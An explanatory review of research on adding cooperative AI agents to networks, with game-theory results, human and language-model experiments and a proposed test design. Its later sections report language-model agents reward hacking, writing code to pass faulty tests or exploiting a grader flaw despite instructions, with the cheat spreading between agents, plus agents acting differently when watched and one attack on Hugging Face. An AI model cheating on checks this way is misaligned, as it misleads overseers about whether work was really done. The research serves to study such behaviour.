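*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models a network where everyone has k neighbours and the added agents sit at random positions. The agents never change their behaviour, while the ordinary players follow death-birth updating. In the basic model, ordinary players copy only one another, so the agents affect them only through payoffs.

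The paper compares two kinds of agent. A neutral agent gives nothing and costs its neighbours nothing. A responsive agent treats each neighbour as that neighbour treats others, so a cooperator earns b − c from it and a defector earns nothing. When b/c is below k, the network alone doesn't favour cooperation. Selection then favours it only if the agents make up more than this share of the population:

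- Responsive agents: ((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1)
- Neutral agents: the same figure divided by c/b

In the paper's main example, k is 4 and b/c is 3.5 (c/b = 0.286), just short of the threshold. The minimum share of cooperative agents is 4.8% if they are responsive and 16.7% if they are neutral. If b/c were 2, these minimums would rise to 33% and 67%.

Neutral agents help because they take up places that ordinary players would otherwise fill, and a cooperator loses no payoff to a neutral neighbour. When neutral agents fill 16.7% of places, an ordinary player with at least one ordinary neighbour to compete with has an average of 1 + 3 × 0.833 = 3.5 ordinary neighbours, which equals b/c. An operator could get much the same effect by removing links.

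Committed cooperators are less effective than neutral agents at converting defectors in this model. They give b to cooperators and defectors alike, while a cooperator still loses c for each of its k neighbours. Adding them therefore doesn't change how cooperating compares with defecting, and no share of them is large enough to convert defectors.

Responsive agents will sometimes misjudge their neighbours. Suppose again that they help a cooperator with probability p and a defector with probability q. Under Fu and colleagues' general formula, the minimum share of responsive agents is then the minimum for perfect recognition divided by p − q. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.2, it rises from 4.8% to 6.3%. If p − q is smaller than c/b, a smaller share of neutral agents than of responsive ones would be enough.

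### Why cooperation peaks at an intermediate share

Passing the minimum only means that selection favours cooperation, so that more than half of the ordinary players cooperate in the long-run average. In the main example, Fu and colleagues' formula gives these averages:

| Share of responsive agents | Ordinary players who cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| 4.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 58% |
| About 41% (the peak) | 78% |
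| 80% | 61% |

With neutral agents, cooperation peaks at only about 56%, when agents make up just under half of the population. In simulations with 800 players, cooperation also peaked when agents made up about 40–50%.

Adding agents beyond the peak reduces cooperation because ordinary players have too few ordinary neighbours to copy. Payoffs can influence whom a player copies only if that player has at least two ordinary neighbours. If everyone has four neighbours, 0.4% of ordinary players have fewer than two ordinary ones when agents make up 10% of the population, and 31% do when agents make up half. At 80% agents the figure is 82%, so chance mostly determines which strategy spreads.

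The paper reports a minimum and an optimum in further simulations where language models controlled the added agents, but the ordinary players were still simulated imitators. The long-run averages are also of limited use for planning, because each simulation in the main example ran for 4 billion steps, or at least 5 million updates per player. If players reconsidered their behaviour once a day, that many updates would take more than 13,000 years.

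### When unconditional helpers work

Other models disagree about committed cooperators. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, found that they had no effect on anyone else. The model is a public goods game for five players with contributions multiplied by r, so contributing pays only if r is above 5. The researchers replaced some of each player's partners with AI agents and let the players' behaviour evolve for 10,000 generations under three policies:

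- **Agents always contribute.** The threshold stayed at 5, because contributors and defectors benefited equally from the agents.
- **Players control the agents.** Players made the agents contribute, which cost the players nothing, and kept their own money. The threshold again stayed at 5. Michigan State University's *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a press release, says this "made the situation worse", but the paper shows only that it didn't help.
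- **Agents mimic the player.** The threshold fell to 2.5 when agents made up a quarter of a player's partners, and to 1.67 when they made up half.

When a player contributes, the mimics in the group contribute too. The threshold, 5/(1 + 4ρ), where ρ is the agents' share of partners, has the same form as Fu and colleagues' condition for responsive agents. But Hintze and Adami count only one player's payoff in each game. In a real group, a mimic's contribution would also reward any defectors present.

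Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, reached a more favourable conclusion about committed cooperators, which they call Samaritan AI. Their model has people playing a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, and the people can copy the agents as well as one another, using the Fermi rule. For the donation game in a very large population where everyone meets everyone, the paper's equations imply two simple results:

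- With committed cooperators, the share of people who cooperate settles at a/(e^(βc) − 1), up to a maximum of 100%. Here a is the number of agents per person and β is the selection strength.
- With responsive agents that recognise everyone correctly, cooperation takes over if the agents make up more than c/b of the population and at least a few people cooperate at the start. Otherwise it dies out.

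With b = 3 and c = 1, the share of people who end up cooperating is:

| Selection strength (β) | 10 committed agents per 100 people | 60 committed agents per 100 people | 10 responsive agents per 100 people | 60 responsive agents per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 6% | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 100% |

Committed cooperators act here as role models, which requires weak selection, as in Cardillo and Masuda's simulations. Responsive agents act through payoffs, so more of them are needed, but they can still work under strong selection. In Booker and colleagues' calculations for 100 people, committed agents also did better under weak selection and responsive agents under strong selection. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) also found that, in a game about making fair offers, agents that discriminate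 between partners did better under strong selection.

Most of the disagreement comes from whether people are assumed to be able to copy the agents. *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests both assumptions. When people could not copy the agents, everyone in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma ended up defecting, whatever the agents did. When people could copy them, cooperative agents raised cooperation, but only if payoffs had a weak influence on whom people copied. Before adding committed cooperators to a Prisoner's Dilemma, an operator therefore needs evidence that others will copy agents that earn less than defectors.

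In a stag hunt, committed cooperators can succeed even if nobody copies them, but the operator must then add enough of them that their share of the whole population alone reaches the tipping point x*. Copying can reduce the number needed.

Guo and colleagues found that in the snowdrift game, agents that always defect can make every person cooperate. With their payoffs (R = 1, S = 0.5, T = 1.2 and P = 0), 71% of people cooperate without any agents, and adding 40 defecting agents per 100 people raises this to 100%. But the people's extra cooperation only offsets the agents' defection, so the share of all players who cooperate is still 71% (100 of 140).

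### Where to place them

A few agents can have a large effect if they have many neighbours. Guo and colleagues put ten agents into a network with hubs and about 10,000 players. The agents made almost no difference when placed at random, but cooperative agents in the ten best-connected positions clearly raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt. The people in these simulations could copy the agents, and many players at once could copy an agent at a hub.

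Qiu's cooperative hubs also raised cooperation in one network of language-model agents, though much less in another. But an operator may not be able to make a new agent a hub, because a new purchasing agent starts with no trading partners. A marketplace or a large supplier already deals with many agents and could adopt a cooperative policy without adding new ones.

### Changing who deals with whom

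Experiments with people suggest that agents can do more by changing the network than by setting an example. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) recruited 1,024 people online and divided them into 64 groups of 16, each of which played for 30 rounds. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2, while people started with an average of 4.4 human neighbours. In each round, 5% of the pairs of people could make or break a link, and the person deciding could see whether the other had just cooperated.

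In most groups, each person was also linked to one bot, a simple program that played the game. Some bots only played, while others also offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a link. Each condition had eight groups.

| What the bots did | People cooperating in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Offered links to change at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
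| Offered a new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offered to cut a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Cooperation declined about as much with bots that always cooperated, or that copied their neighbour's last move (tit-for-tat), as it did without bots. The failure of tit-for-tat is consistent with the models of responsive agents, because there were too few bots to make cooperating profitable. Cooperating cost a person about 27 cents a round across all neighbours and earned 10 cents from the bot. Fu and colleagues' formula would require responsive agents to make up about 39% of a person's neighbours, but here they made up about 18%.

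Offering people new links to cooperators failed because defectors got the offers too and gained more people to exploit. Cutting links to defectors let cooperators form clusters, and cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors. Some of the benefit probably came from giving people more chances to change links, since the bots raised the share of pairs given a chance from 5% to 16%, and even random offers stopped the decline. However, offering links to cooperators raised that share just as much and didn't help.

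A single bot with five links also improved cooperation in eight more groups. It cut its links to neighbours who had defected and formed links with cooperators. It then suggested that these cooperators drop any defectors they were linked to, and introduced them to other cooperators only when they had no defectors left. By the later rounds, more than half of its actions were introductions, which had failed when bots used them from the start.

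Offering to cut links to defectors still had an effect when people were told which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them. An operator could therefore try this openly. The operator would need reliable information about who had defected, which the experiment supplied automatically.

### Steering a population by persuasion

An operator could also use an AI system to persuade players to cooperate. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, simulated this on an 80-agent network with hubs. Every ten steps, the language model Llama 3.3 70B proposed a message campaign, and a selection program chose among six candidates. The researchers designed most of the candidates to break the rules, for example by using fear or misleading claims.

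| How the program chose | Cooperation | Autonomy score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected cooperation | 87.3% | 0.867 |
| Strongest message after a ban on fear, misleading or exaggerated claims and very intense messages | 80.2% | 0.960 |
| The same ban, plus a preference for gentler messages and limits on exposure | 77.0% | 0.985 |

Without rules, the program always selected fear-based messages aimed at the hubs. Cooperation was 10 percentage points higher than with the strictest version, but the autonomy score was 0.12 lower. The simple ban restored most of the lost autonomy score.

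The researchers built the trade-off between cooperation and autonomy into the simulation, so these figures don't measure how much autonomy real people or AI agents would lose to persuasion. The 80 agents were equations, not language models. The simulation multiplied each agent's exposure to messages by its susceptibility. The result raised the agent's chance of cooperating, and the autonomy score fell in proportion to the average of these results. Llama proposed moral appeals and factual claims, and did not write the fear-based messages. The study does illustrate the risk that a program selecting only for cooperation will choose manipulation if manipulation works best and nothing forbids it.

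When AI agents act for users, persuading the agents can also override the users' wishes. If another agent used fear to persuade a purchasing agent to share its quotes, the purchasing agent would count as a cooperator, even though its client never agreed to share them.

### When the other players are AI agents

Most of these models assume that players imitate, which AI agents may not do. Some evidence suggests that language-model agents respond to added cooperators anyway. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports an investment game in which investment normally fell from about 55% over ten rounds. When 10% of the population were "anchoring agents", added to support cooperation, the decline stopped. With 20%, investment rose. If the anchoring agents invested a constant amount, the other agents must have changed their behaviour. Making everyone's behaviour public had an effect comparable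 to adding 10% anchoring agents.

Other models react less. *SODE* (2026) compared groups with no "resilient cooperators" and groups where they made up 40%. With the cooperators present, the written reasoning of models trained to reason step by step shifted modestly towards mutual benefit and stable cooperation. Models trained mainly to follow instructions used cooperative language with or without them and changed little.

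Adding cooperative agents may be unnecessary in a population that already cooperates at a high rate, and a population that never cooperates may ignore them. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that none of its twelve models cooperated within the 20–50% range reported for people in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model either cooperated far more often than that or did not cooperate at all.

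Responsive agents depend on other players noticing that cooperation earns them more, and AI agents can be poor at this. In one of Huynh and colleagues' tests, five scripted partners always gave the maximum, which was enough to meet the group's target. The sixth player would have earned most by giving nothing, but none of the five models tested in that role did so. An agent that ignores payoffs like this may also keep defecting when responsive partners make defection unprofitable, unless its users replace it.

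Timing may also matter. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* found that language-model agents that did not explicitly copy strategies stayed closer to the norm they started with. This is a reason to add cooperative agents when a population first forms, before defection becomes the norm.

Among AI agents, cutting links to defectors should protect cooperators from exploitation even if the agents don't imitate others, as long as they can choose their partners. It is less certain to convert defectors. The people in Shirado and Christakis' experiment changed their behaviour as their neighbourhoods improved, but an agent with fixed instructions might not.

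The operator should also work out who pays for the added agents and who benefits. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studied agents that schedule household appliances when electricity prices depend on demand. The agents could shift a population towards coordination, but under some conditions households without them gained more than those with them. Users may then prefer to wait for others to adopt the agents. A developer that already controls many of the agents could change their default instructions instead of adding more, an approach that *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* recommends testing.

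If agents don't imitate, an operator can use their measured responses to estimate how many committed cooperators to add. Suppose committed cooperators make up a share z of the population, and a share x of the other players cooperate. Then, on average, a share z + (1 − z)x of each player's neighbours cooperate. The operator can put this share into the next-round calculation to find where cooperation will settle.

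The effect of adding committed cooperators can differ greatly between populations. Making a fifth of the Spanish students on the grid committed cooperators would slightly reduce cooperation among the rest, from 37.2% to 36.4%, because students who had just defected were less likely to cooperate when their neighbours did. In the earlier example, players have five neighbours and cooperate 90% or 10% of the time, depending on what most of those neighbours did. If these players start out mostly defecting, about 11% cooperate. Slightly more than 9% committed cooperators would be enough to raise this to about 89%. Both estimates ignore clusters and copies of one model that act alike, which could change the numbers considerably.

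## Running an experiment on a network of AI agents

An operator can try adding cooperators to a test network before adding them to a real population of AI agents. In the closest existing experiment, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) planted one cheating agent, rather than cooperators, in each of several large networks and measured how far cheating spread.

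### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents from bypassing the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test, while cheating agents wrote code designed to pass it.

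The network experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Over five rounds, agents could read the code their six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 others always submitted honest code. The planted honest agents either stayed silent or posted warnings that the test was faulty.

When they stayed silent, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it was 12% in that later round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

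Cheating therefore spread even when a quarter of the population was silently honest, but it stayed much lower when the honest agents spoke up. The silent agents may even have encouraged some cheating, because their neighbours saw their honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with 0% of those who saw no teammates' work.

It is unclear how much of the cheating the planted cheater caused. A cheating rate of 11% in the first round after its cheat would mean that about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in a network cheated. Only six could see the planted agent's code, so most of these early cheats must have had another source. Every network contained a planted cheater, so the experiment doesn't show how far cheating would have spread without one.

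These percentages for cheating by round all come from one programming problem, on which cheating was widespread. The agent counts imply that eight networks worked on it, four with silent honest agents and four with warnings, and that the other four worked on a second problem. No agent cheated in any round on the second problem, although the model and the kind of network were the same, so a result from one task is weak evidence about another.

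### What made agents copy

Submissions in the networks carried no labels, but in Vaid's experiments with smaller teams, a shared record usually marked code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In another experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that had been accepted. When agents also saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied it. Rejection also gave only partial protection. After an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

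Warnings were also less effective when the cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. With no label and one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning in the shared record, rather than the team chat, had almost no effect.

Most agents needed to see only one accepted cheat:

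| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A behaviour can spread from one agent if others copy it after seeing a single example, but it needs a cluster to start from if they copy it only after seeing several. An experiment on cooperation should therefore record how many cooperating neighbours an agent sees before it switches to cooperating. It also needs its own control group, because the rate at which gpt-5.6-luna cheated when it saw no cheating ranged from 4% to 44% in these team experiments.

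Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid did not test the model in a network, where agents that refuse to copy a behaviour might stop it from spreading past them. The ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

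These experiments show that a behaviour can pass between language-model agents on a network, but they did not involve a social dilemma. Cheating did not harm an agent's neighbours and honest work did not benefit them, so there was no benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, to compare with the number of neighbours. Cooperation could be harder to spread than cheating, because cheating helped an agent pass its test, whereas a cooperator gives something up.

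### Cheating that nobody planted

Google DeepMind saw a similar spread in an experiment meant to study collaboration. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that the company gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents could message one another and use a shared library, to which the system added every submission that passed an automatic grader. Their instructions forbade cheating.

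In just under an hour, the agents properly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader. Its method spread through the library, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter audited submissions, boycotted the work or filed complaints. According to Vaid, the agents that reported the cheating had no tools to stop it.

The library probably had much the same effect as an "accepted" label, because it offered agents only work that had passed. But this was a single case study without a comparison group, so it can't show what would have prevented the spread.

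Agents have also influenced each other outside experiments. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, at least one gave the other agents' participation as a reason to continue, according to Anderson.

### Planting cooperators among defectors

The closest test of cooperation is the investment game in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, although it used groups of ten instead of a network. Its anchoring agents put everything they had into the shared pool in every round, and they halted or reversed the decline in investment.

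Afterwards, each of the other agents played one more round with nine strangers and no anchoring agents. The number of anchoring agents it had played with before made no significant difference overall to how much it invested. But this round was also a one-off game without the record of past play, so it doesn't show whether cooperation would have lasted in the original groups if only the anchoring agents had left.

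The experiment proposed below uses 40 agents arranged in a ring, each with four neighbours, the two nearest on either side.

1. **Fix the game.** In each round, every agent chooses one action for all its neighbours. Cooperating costs 1 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 3. Everyone also receives 4 per round, so that no total is negative. With 40 agents and four neighbours each, the death-birth threshold is 38/8, or 4.75, so a b/c of 3 is below it. Don't tell the agents which round is the last. In the game that Huynh and colleagues studied, which had a known end, Qwen3 usually contributed nothing in the final round, even when the group needed its contribution.
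2. **Write down a prediction.** Put the agents' measured response rates into the next-round calculation. Suppose their chance of cooperating rises evenly from 10% with no cooperating neighbours to 50% with four. Cooperation should then settle at 17% without committed cooperators, at 26% if they make up a fifth of the network and at 38% if they make up half. There would be no tipping point.
3. **Start from both extremes.** Give the agents a record of five rounds in which everyone defected, or five in which everyone cooperated, and let them play 30 more. If both starts lead to the same level of cooperation, the population has one stable state. If they stay apart, it may have two. But agents that simply repeat what they see would also stay apart, so this step alone can't establish a tipping point.
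4. **Add committed cooperators.** From the all-defect start, replace 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the agents with scripts that always cooperate, at random positions. The networks from step 3 provide the result for 0%. Count cooperation only among the other agents, and look at each network separately. Near a tipping point, half of the networks might end at 10% and half at 90%, and the average of 50% would describe none of them.
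5. **Change one condition at a time.** Use the share closest to any jump in cooperation, or 20% if there is no jump. The conditions to try are described below.
6. **Remove the committed cooperators.** After round 30, let ordinary agents take over their places, give them the same record of play and continue for 30 rounds. Keep the committed cooperators in some networks for comparison.

The first change in step 5 is to give agents new neighbours every round, which was also the control in the experiments with people.

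Experimenters could test the effect of speech by having the committed cooperators send a fixed message saying that each agent earns 8 more per round when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. In other networks, committed defectors should send the same message. If cooperation rises there too, the message increases cooperation even when its senders defect.

Another set of networks should mix models from several developers, in equal numbers and at random positions. Huynh and colleagues kept each model in a fixed block of positions within each condition, which made it harder to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position.

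The experiment should test the payoffs in three ways: by raising b to 8, which puts b/c above the threshold; by hiding neighbours' earnings; and by paying cooperators a bonus large enough to make cooperation each agent's best choice. Agents that still defect with the bonus are not responding to the payoffs.

The results could be read as follows:

| What the other agents do | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
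| Cooperation jumps at some share and lasts after the committed cooperators leave | The population has a tipping point |
| Cooperation rises gradually and falls after they leave | Agents respond to their neighbours but have no lasting reason to cooperate |
| Cooperation rises only when someone sends the message | Persuasion works, but example does not |
| Cooperation stays the same at every share | Agents follow their instructions or habits whatever their neighbours do |

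Cooperation might also last only because agents remember earlier rounds. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. An experimenter could test whether cooperation depends on memory by replacing a few agents per round with fresh ones that see only their neighbours' latest actions. If the newcomers also learn to cooperate, the population is passing the behaviour on.

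The same procedure can use a real task instead of a table of payoffs. Vaid's agents could each make up to 20 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test. Suppose agents were rewarded for unused calls, and telling one neighbour about a fault took one call and saved that neighbour three. This would be a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, provided each agent knew of a different fault. If one report helped everyone, the game would be closer to a snowdrift game, because each agent would prefer someone else to write it.

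### Counting networks

As in the experiments with people, each network counts as one independent observation. Vaid compared silence with warnings using 764 agents in each condition, but probably only four networks in each. If warnings had no effect, all four networks with warnings would still have less cheating than all four without them about one time in 70. That is reasonable evidence, but much weaker than 764 independent observations in each condition would provide.

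Vaid also compared clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were linked to each other, with networks whose links were random. Cheating reached 26% in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones. The counts suggest two networks of each kind. Even if both random networks had more cheating than both clustered ones, a split that clean, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in three.

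If none of the ten networks in a condition tips, the true chance of tipping could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 networks, the limit falls to about 10%. Results from networks that all use the same task and model also may not hold for other tasks or models, so some of the effort should go into repeating the main comparison on other tasks.

With ten networks per condition, the proposed procedure needs about 140 networks: 20 for the two starts, 50 for the five shares of committed cooperators and 70 for the seven changes in step 5. Testing every combination of shares and changes would take 4,320. The smaller design can miss effects that depend on two conditions together, such as Vaid's finding that warnings worked much better when the record had not accepted the cheat. An experimenter who expects such an effect should test that pair directly.

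### How the test can mislead

Models are trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and labeling the options "Cooperate" and "Defect" can change their choices. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters on a neutrally worded version of the game. The models cooperated 89–100% of the time with those labels, but 36–52% of the time when the options were labeled "Circle" and "Square" and the payoffs stayed the same.

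Neutral labels may not be enough to keep models from recognizing the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never named the game and called the options blue and yellow, but it took this presentation from published experiments with people, and models may have read those too. New payoffs and an unfamiliar task are safer.

The order of the options can matter as much as their names. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. An experimenter should therefore randomise the order for each agent.

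The same study included a version of the game in which cooperating always gave the highest payoff. One model cooperated in every round but the last, where it defected 32% of the time. Last-round defection is familiar from the ordinary game, but here it only lowered the model's payoff. The proposed procedure's bonus for cooperators would reveal this kind of habit.

Agents may also be following the prompt instead of responding to their neighbours. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone and were told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among team members who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. In Huynh and colleagues' game, a rewording that changed none of the rules lowered Grok 4.20's average contribution from 35 units to 21.

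The test should therefore use several wordings of the instructions that the agents will have in deployment. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also varies how the prompt presents an agent's persona and memory. The committed cooperators should be simple scripts, because a model instructed to cooperate might not always do so.

Networks of identical copies can be misleading even if the copies don't make the same random choices. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Eight of them almost always defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. The researchers then told each model how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own. Six models never cooperated at 0% similarity, always cooperated at 100%, and switched fully to cooperation somewhere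 between 60% and 80%.

This can be a selfish choice. Suppose an agent believes its partner will make the same choice as itself with probability s and will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth sb − c and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better for the agent if s is above c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1. An agent that reasons this way could cooperate throughout a test with its own copies and then defect against other developers' agents. The prompt should therefore give agents the same information about their partners that they will have in deployment.

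Mixed networks can also show how fragile cooperation is. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that when the game used its usual name and the models didn't reason first, any two of the larger models cooperated in every round. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one that defected, both ended up defecting almost all the time. In Huynh and colleagues' game, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

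Finally, agents may behave differently when they suspect a test, or when others can see what they do. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, GPT-4.1 usually invested less than it expected others to invest. It invested more than it expected from others only when everyone's investments were public and a fifth of the group were anchoring agents. A test in which every action is public may therefore overestimate cooperation in a market where most deals are private.

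The best check is to compare the test results with the agents' logs from real use. Suppose agents with two cooperating neighbours out of four cooperate 60% of the time in the test but 30% in the logs. Unless differences in tasks or payoffs explain the gap, a tipping point measured in the test should not be used to decide how many cooperators to add.
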